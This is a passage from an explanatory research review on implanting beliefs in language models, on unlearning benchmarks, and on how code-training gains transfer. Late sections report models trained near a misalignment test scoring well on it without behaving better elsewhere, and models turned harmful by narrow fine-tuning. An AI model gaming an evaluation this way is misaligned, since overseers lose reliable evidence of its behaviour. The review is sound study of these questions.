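Grafting avoided 68 per cent of the drift on Qwen3-14B, measured against the made-up entities, and 78 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. But it also weakened the intended behaviour. On Llama, the behaviour score was 42.5 with grafting and 74.6 with ordinary training, so some of grafting's advantage may come from a weaker intervention.

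A comparison on five false facts addresses this objection. Nutter and colleagues used the earliest point in ordinary training at which the model believed the facts at least as strongly as the grafted model did. The preferences column shows how decisively a model chooses between pairs of options, from 0 if it is evenly split on every pair to 100 if it is always certain.

| Model | Belief in the false facts | Real minus made-up | Capability | Preferences |
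|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary training, complete | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary training, matched | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

At about the same strength of belief, ordinary training lost 27.0 points of separation and grafting lost 6.8. Stopping ordinary training early did not preserve separation, which was lower at the matched point than at the end. The drift from false facts was much smaller than from the documents about behaviours, where ordinary training left a separation of only 31.4, so that figure should not be generalised to all synthetic document fine-tuning.

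Further experiments support the idea that the stage of training matters. Nutter and colleagues trained updates at several stages of OLMo 3, a model family with published checkpoints from every stage, and applied each update to the final assistant. The assistant's separation was 72.1 without an update, 69.5 with the update from before post-training, and between 41.8 and 48.7 with the updates from later stages. They also carried out the compute-intensive procedure once, with a short post-training of their own. The resulting model believed in the entities invented in the documents but rated other made-up entities only 5 points more real than a control model did.

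Document tags are an easier remedy. Slocum and colleagues tagged their documents, but Nutter and colleagues tested tags only in runs separate from their main ones. With ordinary training, tags lowered the average score of made-up entities from 58.8 to 27.7 and that of fictional ones from 51.7 to 25.7. With grafting, tags lowered the scores from 23.2 to 9.7 and from 29.9 to 16.0, respectively.

Nutter and colleagues write that the tags "largely" remove the drift, but a score of 27.7 for things that don't exist is still high. The tags also weakened the intended behaviour, by 12.8 points with ordinary training and 9.6 with grafting. When the team applied the updates at 1.5 times their trained strength, grafting's advantage in separation returned, at 30 to 52 points. Part of the tags' protection may therefore come from shrinking the whole change, including the intended part.

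### Facts supplied in the prompt

Both procedures need a new training run for every set of claims. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger published a method that trains a model once to believe whatever fact a developer later puts in a marked part of its system prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and placed the matching fact in the marked part before each document. They trained the model to produce the documents but not the prompts, then gave it new facts and asked it questions about them.

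An answer counts as belief only if the model acts on the fact and never cites the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B's answers met this standard 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. For 50 facts from other sources, half of them false edits from RippleEdits, the rate rose from about 16 per cent with 100 training facts to about 60 per cent with 4,000.

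This design largely avoids the problem of the nearest document. Sutradhar and Roger removed any test fact that also appeared in training or closely resembled a training fact, so the model had read no documents that spelled out the test fact's consequences. The model still came close to models trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact on causal questions and Fermi estimates, except for events after the cutoff. However, some of the questions contain strong hints. One is how many years separate the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account", and that wording encourages the model to rely on the prompt.

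The method also preserved most of the model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones, while training on a single fact damaged that ability. This is consistent with narrow training data contributing to the drift, although the two kinds of training differ in other ways. The beliefs were less robust than those from separate training runs, and the model gave them up more often when a user insisted they were wrong.

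Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning where it came from. Belief rates rose, and in some tests they matched those of separate training runs. But the reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more firmly. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this possibility. They searched a readout of the model's internal signals for words such as "false" and "wrong", and found no sign that the model was treating the facts as false.

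The method worked less well on Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model tested. After training on 1,000 or more facts, the model acted on new facts about 90 per cent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. It applied the facts to new questions mostly by following an instruction, and measuring reach alone would have made this look like belief.

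## Unlearning: accuracy measured by distance from the removed topic

Unlearning removes knowledge from a model. Researchers usually test it with a forget set of questions about the removed topic and a retain set about everything else. The retain set often comes from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and few of its questions are closely related to the removed topic. An unlearning method that removed ordinary immunology along with hazardous virology could therefore get good results on both sets. In December 2025, Rinberg and colleagues published *RippleBench*, which covers the topics in between with questions at measured distances from the removed topic.

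### Three definitions and a pipeline

Let θ be the original model, θ′ the model after unlearning, and U(θ, c) the original model's score on a concept c, such as the share of questions about c that it answers correctly. The knowledge-delta is the loss on that concept:

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

The semantic distance d(c, c′) is any number, zero or above, that expresses how far apart two concepts are. It need not be the same in both directions. The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss over all concepts c′ at that distance from the target c:

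R(x) = E[Δ(c′) | d(c, c′) = x]

If the original model correctly answers 70 per cent of the questions at distance x and the unlearned model correctly answers 55 per cent, the ripple effect R(x) is 15 points. Plotting R(x) against x gives a reach curve, but this curve combines reach with spillover because the formula counts intended and damaging drops in accuracy in the same way. Rinberg and colleagues assume that developers want large drops near the target and small ones far away, but do not specify what should happen in between.

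Their pipeline has four stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 names the main topic of each of the 1,273 items in the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. This gives 584 seed topics.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each seed topic and ranks them.
3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five questions about them, each with four options.
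4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the tester averages the losses at each distance.

The result is 352,961 different questions. For the seed topic "Influenza B virus", the articles drift away from the subject like this:

| Rank | Example of an article |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Influenza A virus |
| 10–50 | Viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle |
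| 250–500 | Herd immunity |
| Over 500 | Berkeley DB (database software) |

Rank is a rough measure because some subjects have more related articles than others. The 400th article for influenza may still be about something similar, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be unrelated. The main results therefore use the similarity score, and an appendix repeats them by rank.

An article can be close to one seed topic and far from another. Rinberg and colleagues count it at every distance where it appears, so each question enters the averages nearly eight times. This can mislead because the unlearning methods target hazardous biology as a whole. An article ranked 600th for one seed topic may be the closest neighbour of another, and a loss of accuracy on it would look like damage far from the removed topic. Measuring each article from its nearest seed topic would avoid this,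 just as measuring from the nearest document does for implanted claims. Rinberg and colleagues mention that option but chose the simpler count.

### Different methods, different curves

The paper evaluates eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using models that other researchers had already trained and released. Every method reduced accuracy most near the removed topic, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered as distance grew. The paper plots accuracy against distance without giving exact figures, but the curves clearly differ in shape.

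With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the topic, accuracy recovers smoothly with distance from the topic. RR and PB&J, which alter the model's internal signals for the topic, leave accuracy on distant articles close to the original. GradDiff raises the model's error on the text to be forgotten while keeping it low on other text, and TAR trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. Both cause steep accuracy losses at every distance. An earlier evaluation scored the same methods on MMLU and reported little general damage.

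The curves also depend on when training stops. With ELM, accuracy drops sharply at first and then partly recovers. With RMU, which disturbs the model's internal signals for hazardous text, accuracy keeps falling. A developer who picks the version with the lowest score on the removed topic may therefore pick one that has lost more accuracy on other topics.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that a curve depends mainly on the method and hardly on the model. ELM produced nearly identical curves on Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. There is less evidence for RMU, which they ran only on Llama and Zephyr, and they ran the other six methods on only one model each. If the pattern holds, a developer could measure a method's typical spillover on a small model before using the method on a larger one.

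### What a good score on the original test leaves open

The unlearned models did far worse on the original WMDP items than on questions about the closest Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave most of the underlying concept in place. If they are right, a good unlearning score on WMDP shows that the model fails those 1,273 items but is weak evidence that it has lost the topic.

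The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because moving from a WMDP item to its neighbour changes both the topic and the source of the question. Claude wrote the neighbouring questions from encyclopedia articles, and they may be easier. The benchmark has 2,466 new questions about the seed topics. Comparing those with the WMDP items would show how much of the gap comes from rewriting the questions, and comparing them with the nearest neighbours would show how much comes from changing the topic. The gap is also much smaller when the horizontal axis shows similarity instead of rank.

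The answer key is also unbalanced. The correct option is B or C in 81.7 per cent of the generated questions, so a model that always chose C would score 44.1 per cent and one that always chose D would score 8.1 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't affect the losses, since both models see the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for certain letters. A badly damaged model may choose the same letter every time, and its apparent loss could then vary by up to 36 points depending on the letter. Shuffling the options would remove the problem.

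A high score on a neighbouring article is not always a failure either. A developer removing hazardous virology would want the model to keep most of its knowledge of influenza, because doctors need a model that has it. The gap shows incomplete removal only if the neighbouring article belongs to the topic the developer wanted to remove.

### Human checks and bad neighbours

To check the pipeline, 61 crowd workers compared pairs of articles, giving more than 5,200 responses. When one article was among the ten closest to a topic and the other was far away, the workers picked the closer one 85 to 97 per cent of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance. The distances are therefore reliable for sorting articles into broad bands, but not for ranking them exactly.

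The workers answered 71 to 76 per cent of the questions correctly when given the extracted facts and 46 to 48 per cent without them, so the facts do contain the answers. But the workers saw only school-level questions and hazardous-biology questions that Claude had classed as easy. The harder specialist questions had no comparable check.

Some of the nearest articles resemble the removed topic only in name. For "Agent Orange", the herbicide, the nearest article is about an album, articles on other herbicides come third, and the seventh is about the colour orange. A model could forget everything about herbicides and still do well on several of the questions ranked closest, which would make the removal look narrower than it was.

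Multiple-choice questions can also miss a loss, because recognising the right option is easier than explaining it. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looks for benign questions that a model answers badly after unlearning and has a judge score the written answers. With one unlearning method, 89.7 per cent of the answers to 600 such questions scored below 2. Adding the same questions to the material that training was meant to preserve reduced the share only to 62.0 per cent. These figures show that such holes are hard to repair, but not how common they are, because the search selects for failures.

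### GONE: removed facts in longer chains

Semantic distance can't show whether a model still uses a removed fact in its reasoning. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, March 2026) tests for this with facts from Wikidata. If the target is the fact that Andrew Stanton directed WALL-E, a two-hop question asks which country the film's director is a citizen of, and a three-hop question asks for that country's capital. Like MQuAKE, GONE counts the target as a hop, so these questions are one and two hops away by the definition used here.

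The developer trains the model only on direct questions about the target. The tests also include reworded questions, inverse questions that start from the other end of the fact, and the longer chains. Other questions check facts the model should keep, which are about the same subject but involve a different kind of relation, such as the film's genre. A Wikidata search confirms that no path of up to three links leads from the kept answer to the removed one.

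Dahal and colleagues score forgetting as 1 minus the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's answer. This score needs a baseline because Mistral-7B scored 0.582 on the longer chains before any unlearning, when it already gave less than half of the expected words. The share of the original performance that a method removed is 1 − (1 − after) ÷ (1 − before), where "before" and "after" are the forgetting scores before and after unlearning. The table gives this share as a percentage for ordinary questions, calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the recall of facts the model should have kept.

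| Model | Method | Direct | Inverse | Longer chains | Kept facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 17.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 0.728, 0.746 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 60.6 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 0.728, 0.938 |
| Llama-3-8B | NEDS | 100 | 69.6 | 100 | 0.728, 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient ascent | 98.0 | −6.6 | 46.9 | 0.653, 0.834 |
| Mistral-7B | NPO | 98.9 | 57.5 | 99.5 | 0.653, 0.717 |
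| Mistral-7B | NEDS | 100 | 31.1 | 99.8 | 0.653, 0.839 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the removed answers less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this more cautiously, using the original model as a reference. NEDS, the paper's own method, combines NPO with ordinary training on ten neighbouring facts so the model keeps them.

Relative to the baseline, gradient ascent on Mistral removed nearly all of the performance on direct questions but less than half of the performance on longer chains. That gap is much wider than the one between its raw scores, 0.985 and 0.778. In five of the six rows, unlearning removed even less of the performance on inverse questions, although they require no additional fact. As with ROME's edits, a change in one direction often fails to carry over to the other.

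The results can't show how forgetting changes with distance, because Dahal and colleagues pool the two-hop and three-hop questions. They also include no chains that should have survived unlearning, so a method that ruined the model's ability to combine facts would get a perfect score on the longer chains. NEDS never made Llama refuse to answer, so the model must have produced wrong answers or meaningless text, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

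Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Recall of the kept facts rose after most of the interventions, which suggests the score partly reflects how the model phrases its answers. NEDS has a direct forgetting score of 0.062 on Llama in an appendix but 1.000 in the main results.

Counting hops also hides differences between kinds of inference. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds and measured the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, as in the table above. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent and NPO removed almost the same share on direct questions, 72.0 and 71.9 per cent. On questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise, gradient ascent removed 88.6 per cent and NPO only 26.8 per cent. On questions that require eliminating the alternatives, both removed about a third. A test that used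 only simple chains would have missed most of these differences.

### What each distance misses

A question about the capital of a film director's country is far from the film in meaning. RippleBench would probably not include it, and if it did, it would average the score with those for questions about unrelated articles. GONE includes such questions, so it can detect when a supposedly removed fact still supports a conclusion.

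GONE is much weaker at detecting damage near the target, because its kept facts are chosen to be logically remote from the removed answer. For example, NEDS left most of GONE's kept facts intact, but when Dahal and colleagues ran it on the older benchmark *RWKU*, accuracy on neighbouring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 57.7 per cent. Four other methods left it between 81.9 and 86.7 per cent. RippleBench was designed to find this sort of damage, including to topics that appear alongside the target in the training text but have no logical connection with it.

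A model may store a fact separately even when that fact follows logically from others it has learned. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a small model on invented facts with the same structure as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". They then made the model forget where people work by training it to give the same employer for everyone. With full fine-tuning, the model forgot the employers almost completely, yet its answers about where people live hardly changed. It had seen those answers in training too, and apparently stored them as separate facts. A chain of facts in Wikidata therefore shows how a model could infer an answer, but the model may also have stored the answer directly.

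### Removing the facts behind a fact

Editing tests check the consequences of a new fact. For unlearning, the facts from which someone could deduce the target also matter. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone can deduce the unlearned fact using the rules of their invented family. They call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from what the model retains.

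There are often several ways to stop the target from being deduced, since forgetting either of Xavier's relationships would break the deduction. Wu and colleagues therefore look for minimal sets of facts whose removal is enough. If U is the set of facts that the model lost and U* is one of these minimal sets, the recall of an unlearning method is the largest value of |U ∩ U*| ÷ |U*| over all the minimal sets. Each of the four methods they tested either left the target deducible or made the model forget more than 20 per cent of the irrelevant facts, even though it had only one fact to remove.

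*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) takes the idea to real models by asking each one for related facts from which the target might follow. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, go on to remove such facts. They search the model for paths that support the target and select the cheapest set of facts that interrupts every path, where a fact costs more to remove if the model is more confident of it. These are their results with NPO, on a scale from 0 to 1:

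| Model | Facts removed | Supporting paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.794 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and cheapest set | 0.926 | 0.777 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and cheapest set | 0.700 | 0.900 |

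Removing every supporting fact eliminated all of Gemma's original answers to nearby questions and reduced its score on a separate reasoning test to zero, so its perfect forgetting score is not evidence of selective unlearning. Removing only a minimal set of facts avoided this collapse but left many inference paths usable.

In the first row, most of the supporting paths weakened even though nobody trained Qwen to forget any supporting fact. RippleBench would record the loss of those nearby facts as a ripple, and a developer might regard it as damage, but here it counts as success.

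### How far removal ought to reach

Whether such a loss is required depends on whether the developer wants untraining or unlearning, as Triantafillou and colleagues define them. Untraining should produce a model like one trained on the full training data minus the examples the developer supplies for removal, while unlearning should produce a model like one trained on that data minus every example of the same concept.

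They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still classifies circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong because stars are rare. Untraining should therefore change only the answer for the star, while unlearning "circles and stars" should remove the model's knowledge of both shapes.

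Suppose someone asks a company to delete a document stating that two people are siblings. If other documents name their parents, a model that had never seen the deleted document could still infer the relationship. Under untraining, correct answers to the sibling question and to questions further along the chain of inference are therefore not failures. But if the purpose is to keep the relationship secret, a correct answer to the sibling question is a leak, and the company also has to remove some of the supporting facts.

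Triantafillou and colleagues class the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning, so the reference is the model trained without S(full). With such a model, RippleBench's total loss on any topic could be split in two:

U(original) − U(unlearned) = [U(original) − U(reference)] + [U(reference) − U(unlearned)]

The first bracket is the loss that should occur. The second is spillover if it is positive and incomplete removal if it is negative. Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent on immunology, the reference 66 and the unlearned model 55. Of the 15 points lost, 4 are a necessary result of removing the topic and 11 are spillover.

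Researchers could make this calculation for small models trained on controlled data, as in *Behemoth*. For a large model, they would need to find every example of the topic in its training data and retrain without them. The definition also doesn't work for broad abilities learned from many kinds of example, since these don't come from any particular subset of the data. In practice, a developer has to decide in advance which neighbouring topics belong to the removed one and how much accuracy the model should lose on each. RippleBench's questions aren't yet labelled this way.

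## The Generalization Spectrum: how far one solved problem transfers

*The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines distance by what a test problem still shares with a problem the model trained on. It uses competitive programming problems, where a solution counts only if the program passes every test case. Counting hops doesn't work for a skill, because learning to solve one programming problem gives the model no premise from which other answers follow. Semantic distance also fits poorly, since two problems can tell different stories and have the same solution.

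### Five levels

The Generalization Spectrum takes 64 training problems from the contest site Codeforces and pairs each with tests at increasing distance from it. Each level is meant to remove one more feature that the test shares with the training problem. The similarity column compares the wording of the training and test problem statements (1 means identical), and higher ratings mean harder problems.

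| Level | Test | Feature removed | Similarity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The training problem, in Python | None | n/a | 1706 |
| 1 | The same problem, in C++ | Programming language | 1.000 | 1706 |
| 2 | The same task in a new story | Story | 0.513 | 1736 |
| 3 | Another problem of the same family | Task, solution and test cases | 0.373 | 1905 |
| 4 | An unrelated problem | Family | 0.346 | 2076 |

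In one training problem, a girl must cross a two-row maze whose cells turn to lava and back, and the program must report after each change whether a route to the exit remains. The new story replaces the maze with two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The input and output stay the same, so a program that solves the maze also solves the railway. A family is a broad kind of algorithm, such as graph methods, and the problem from the same family asks for the smallest number of buses needed to travel between two cities.

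GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Gemini 3 Pro then solved each one without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original test cases. This check is a firmer basis for the expected answers than the hand-written rules of RippleEdits. A model that has learned the solution should solve the railway problem as often as the maze problem, and should also solve the C++ version if it knows C++. This expectation doesn't apply at levels 3 and 4, because solving one problem doesn't imply that a model can solve a different one.

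### Matching on the training problems

Zhang and colleagues mainly compare two ways of training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and Python code in a reference solution to each problem. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem eight times, and training makes the attempts that pass every test case more likely.

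Further training raises both near and far scores. As reinforcement learning continued, success on the training problems rose from 0.41 to 0.80, and success in C++ rose from 0.34 to 0.72. Comparing an early version of one method with a late version of another could produce a large difference in transfer even if the methods were equally good. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues save the model at regular intervals and compare methods only where they do about equally well at level 0. Supervised fine-tuning took 1,900 steps to reach about 0.7, and reinforcement learning took 220.

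*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) used a similar idea earlier. It defines effective robustness as how much a model's accuracy on a changed test set exceeds what its accuracy on the original set would predict. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also compared the two training methods at equal success on a new task, but measured how much the models lost of their older abilities. Reinforcement learning left these abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning eroded them.

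Matching becomes unreliable when the target score is close to its maximum. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that the broad misalignment caused by some narrow fine-tuning appears after the model has nearly finished learning the trained task. Two versions of a model can therefore have almost the same target score and behave very differently elsewhere. Matching at a score of 0.7 makes it easier to tell them apart.

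### Gain, headroom and the near-far gap

Let rᵢ(M) be the share of attempts that the unmodified model M gets right at level i, and rᵢ(M′) the share after training. The headroom is the share that M still gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues define the gain and the normalized gain as:

Gain(i) = rᵢ(M′) − rᵢ(M)

Gainₙ(i) = Gain(i) ÷ (1 − rᵢ(M))

The near-far gap is the average normalized gain at levels 1 and 2 minus the average at levels 3 and 4. These are the results when both methods score about 0.7 on the training problems:

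| | Training problem | C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Normalized gain, supervised | 58.1% | 26.3% | 0.0% | −7.9% | −2.6% |
| Normalized gain, reinforcement | 61.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% | 11.1% | 15.5% |

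In C++, supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 0.20 out of a possible 0.76, a normalized gain of 26.3 per cent. When the problems were set in a new story, it gained nothing, scoring 0.29 before and after training. Reinforcement learning kept some gain at every level. Dividing each normalized gain by the normalized gain on the training problems gives a rough measure of reach. For reinforcement learning, this ratio is 0.82 in C++ and 0.32 in a new story. For supervised fine-tuning, it is 0.45 and zero.

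The near-far gap is harder to interpret. For supervised fine-tuning it is 13.2 − (−5.3), or 18.4 points allowing for rounding, and for reinforcement learning it is 35.2 − 13.3, or 21.9. Reinforcement learning has the wider gap even though it did better at every level. A method that taught the model nothing would have a gap of zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the near and far averages.

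Normalizing by headroom changes little here, because the unmodified model's scores are all between 0.22 and 0.29. It matters more when starting scores differ widely. Education researchers use the same formula to compare classes, and *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) finds it biased towards classes that start with high scores. A rise of 0.1 is 12.5 per cent of the headroom for a class that starts at 0.2, but 50 per cent for one that starts at 0.8. Headroom is also the wrong divisor for a loss. The supervised model's fall from 0.24 to 0.18 on problems of the same family is 7.9 per cent of the headroom but a quarter of the model's original success rate.

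### Whose solutions the model imitates

To find out why supervised fine-tuning failed on the new stories, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the failed programs by cause. On the training problems, the number that used the wrong kind of algorithm fell from 116 for the unmodified model to 62 after supervised fine-tuning and 44 after reinforcement learning. On the new stories, the corresponding counts were 177, 172 and 125. The supervised model had apparently learned which algorithm goes with which problem statement.

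With the matching solved problem in its prompt and no training, the model scored 0.57 in C++ and 0.63 in the new story, so it could carry over a solution it was shown. Supervised fine-tuning therefore failed to make the solution usable in a new setting. Similarly, a model can fail to use an edited fact to answer a question that it answers correctly when the fact is in its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues point to programs that don't compile to explain the C++ results. On average, these made up 17.6 per cent of the supervised model's attempts and 5.5 per cent of the reinforcement-trained model's. But results from their own variants suggest that compilation failures explain little of the difference. When the model imitated its own correct solutions, only 6.8 per cent of its C++ programs failed to compile, yet it did no better in C++ than the model that imitated the reference solutions. The table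 compares the variants at a score of about 0.6 on the training problems.

| Training | Steps | C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference solutions | 900 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Imitating GPT-OSS-20B's solutions | 400 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 250 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 170 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
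| Reinforcement learning with the key idea as a hint | 60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Self-distillation | 60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On the two farthest levels, training the model to imitate its own solutions worked almost as well as reinforcement learning. Much of the advantage at those levels therefore seems to come from training on text that the model would have written anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about forgetting. They found that a model loses more of its older abilities as the KL divergence grows, a measure of how far its output probabilities on the new task have moved from the original model's. In a small image-classification experiment, a model trained by imitation forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning when they chose the answers to imitate so that this divergence stayed as low as possible.

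Self-distillation, which trains the model to answer as it would with the reference solution in its prompt, beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning at both near levels but did worse than the unmodified model at both far ones. Testing only near or only far levels would therefore produce the wrong ranking. Hints had a similar but milder effect. With them, the model learned the training problems in about a third of the steps but gained less or nothing on distant problems.

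### Gains that didn't travel from the training problems

At about 0.7, reinforcement learning gained 0.12 on unrelated problems, 0.08 on problems of the same family and 0.14 in new stories. If the model were carrying over particular solutions, the gain on unrelated problems should be by far the smallest. Reinforcement learning's lead over supervised fine-tuning also doesn't shrink with distance, staying at 0.14 at levels 2, 3 and 4.

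Subtracting the gain on unrelated problems gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from training on the matching problem. In new stories, only 0.02 is left for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In C++, 0.26 is left for reinforcement learning and 0.22 for supervised fine-tuning. By this estimate, the two methods transfer particular solutions about equally well and differ mainly in how they affect the model's general programming ability. The estimate assumes that a general improvement adds the same amount at every level, which may not be true.

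The timing also points to a general improvement. After 100 steps of imitating its own solutions, the model scored only 0.38 on the training problems but already 0.35 on unrelated ones, up from 0.22. By 500 steps, it scored 0.71 on the training problems and 0.33 on unrelated ones. Training may have taught the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit and put its program in the final code block, the only part the testers run, though Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

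Better answer formatting can account for much of an apparent gain. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) re-scored the answers of four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, 82 per cent of the apparent gain came from models writing their answers where the scoring program looked for them. For a larger pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised scores in every topic of a mathematics test. For some training problems, it attributes much of the rise to better formatting. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and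 describes the cause as still disputed.

### Small samples and uneven distances

With 64 problems and a score of 0.3, the usual standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 64), or about 0.057, so the 95 per cent interval is about ±0.11. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals tend to be too narrow for small tests. But Zhang and colleagues average eight attempts per problem and give every method the same problems, which makes comparisons more precise than the formula implies. Reinforcement learning's lead in C++ is probably real, but the supervised model's small losses on distant problems and the 0.02 left over in new stories could be noise.

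There is a larger discrepancy between two appendix tables. For what seems to be the same supervised model after 500 steps, one table gives a new-story score of 0.32 and the other gives 0.14, possibly because the second score comes from an earlier set of stories.

Two further experiments support the near results better than the far ones. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scoring about 0.5 on the training problems, reinforcement learning reached 0.13 in C++ and 0.25 in new stories, compared with 0.06 and 0.20 for supervised fine-tuning. When Qwen was trained on 256 problems instead of 64, reinforcement learning still outperformed supervised fine-tuning at the near levels, but the two methods' scores converged at the far levels.

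The Llama results also show that the levels do not form a single scale. Before training, the model scored 0.02 in C++ and 0.16 on new stories, so the supposedly more distant test was easier. The new-story tests apparently return to Python, so they share the solved problem's programming language but not its story.

The last two levels are hard to tell apart. Their wording is almost equally far from that of the training problems, and the unrelated problems have higher difficulty ratings. Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that the unmodified model sometimes solved, so it solves both levels about equally often, but training may still help less on harder problems. Their example of an unrelated problem is to determine whether a network contains a path of a given length, which seems about as close to the maze problem as the bus problem is.

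Distance from the paired problem can also be misleading, because each model trains on all 64 problems at once. The unrelated problems cover 23 of the 27 algorithm categories in the training set, so many of them probably resemble some other training problem. Measuring from the nearest training problem would be better, as with RippleBench's seed topics.

These results don't rule out generalization from supervised fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Its score rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on a programming test and from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on a science test. The gains had been small after one pass through the data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that supervised fine-tuning generalizes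 when its training data cover the solution methods that new problems need, but 64 reference solutions cover very few of those methods.

### From programs to behaviour

Distance can also be defined by shared features outside code. In the earlier example of training a model on medical conversations to admit uncertainty, the probes could keep the same case but ask for an email instead of a chat reply, then change the patient's story, then the medical question, and finally move to tenancy law. It would be better to change features both one at a time and in combination, since a change of format may not be a smaller step than a change of story. Matching also works here, with the rate of the trained behaviour on the training prompts replacing success at level 0. Unrelated probes can still detect a general shift.

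The proof that two tests require the same answer doesn't carry over. Running the maze program on the railway's test cases shows whether those two problems require the same answer, but no program can establish that two patients call for the same degree of caution. People have to judge that, and someone or something also has to score the replies.

Scoring seems the easier of the two problems. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a language model to sort replies into categories such as accepting or declining extra resources. The scorer agreed with reviewers on 96 per cent of replies that took a clear position. It accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would.

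Matching models by behaviour can also mislead, because models that behave alike in one setting may differ in another. Kaplan compared a Qwen model trained on medical advice that was 75 per cent harmful with one trained only on correct advice. With written reasoning on, the first model gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions and the second gave none, so an auditor might have treated them as matched. With reasoning off, the first model gave harmful answers to 42 per cent.

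A model can also score well on tests close to its training examples without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its misalignment tests. The model then did better on that test, but not on separate automated audits.

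## Unsafe and sycophantic behaviour: spread from one advice domain to others

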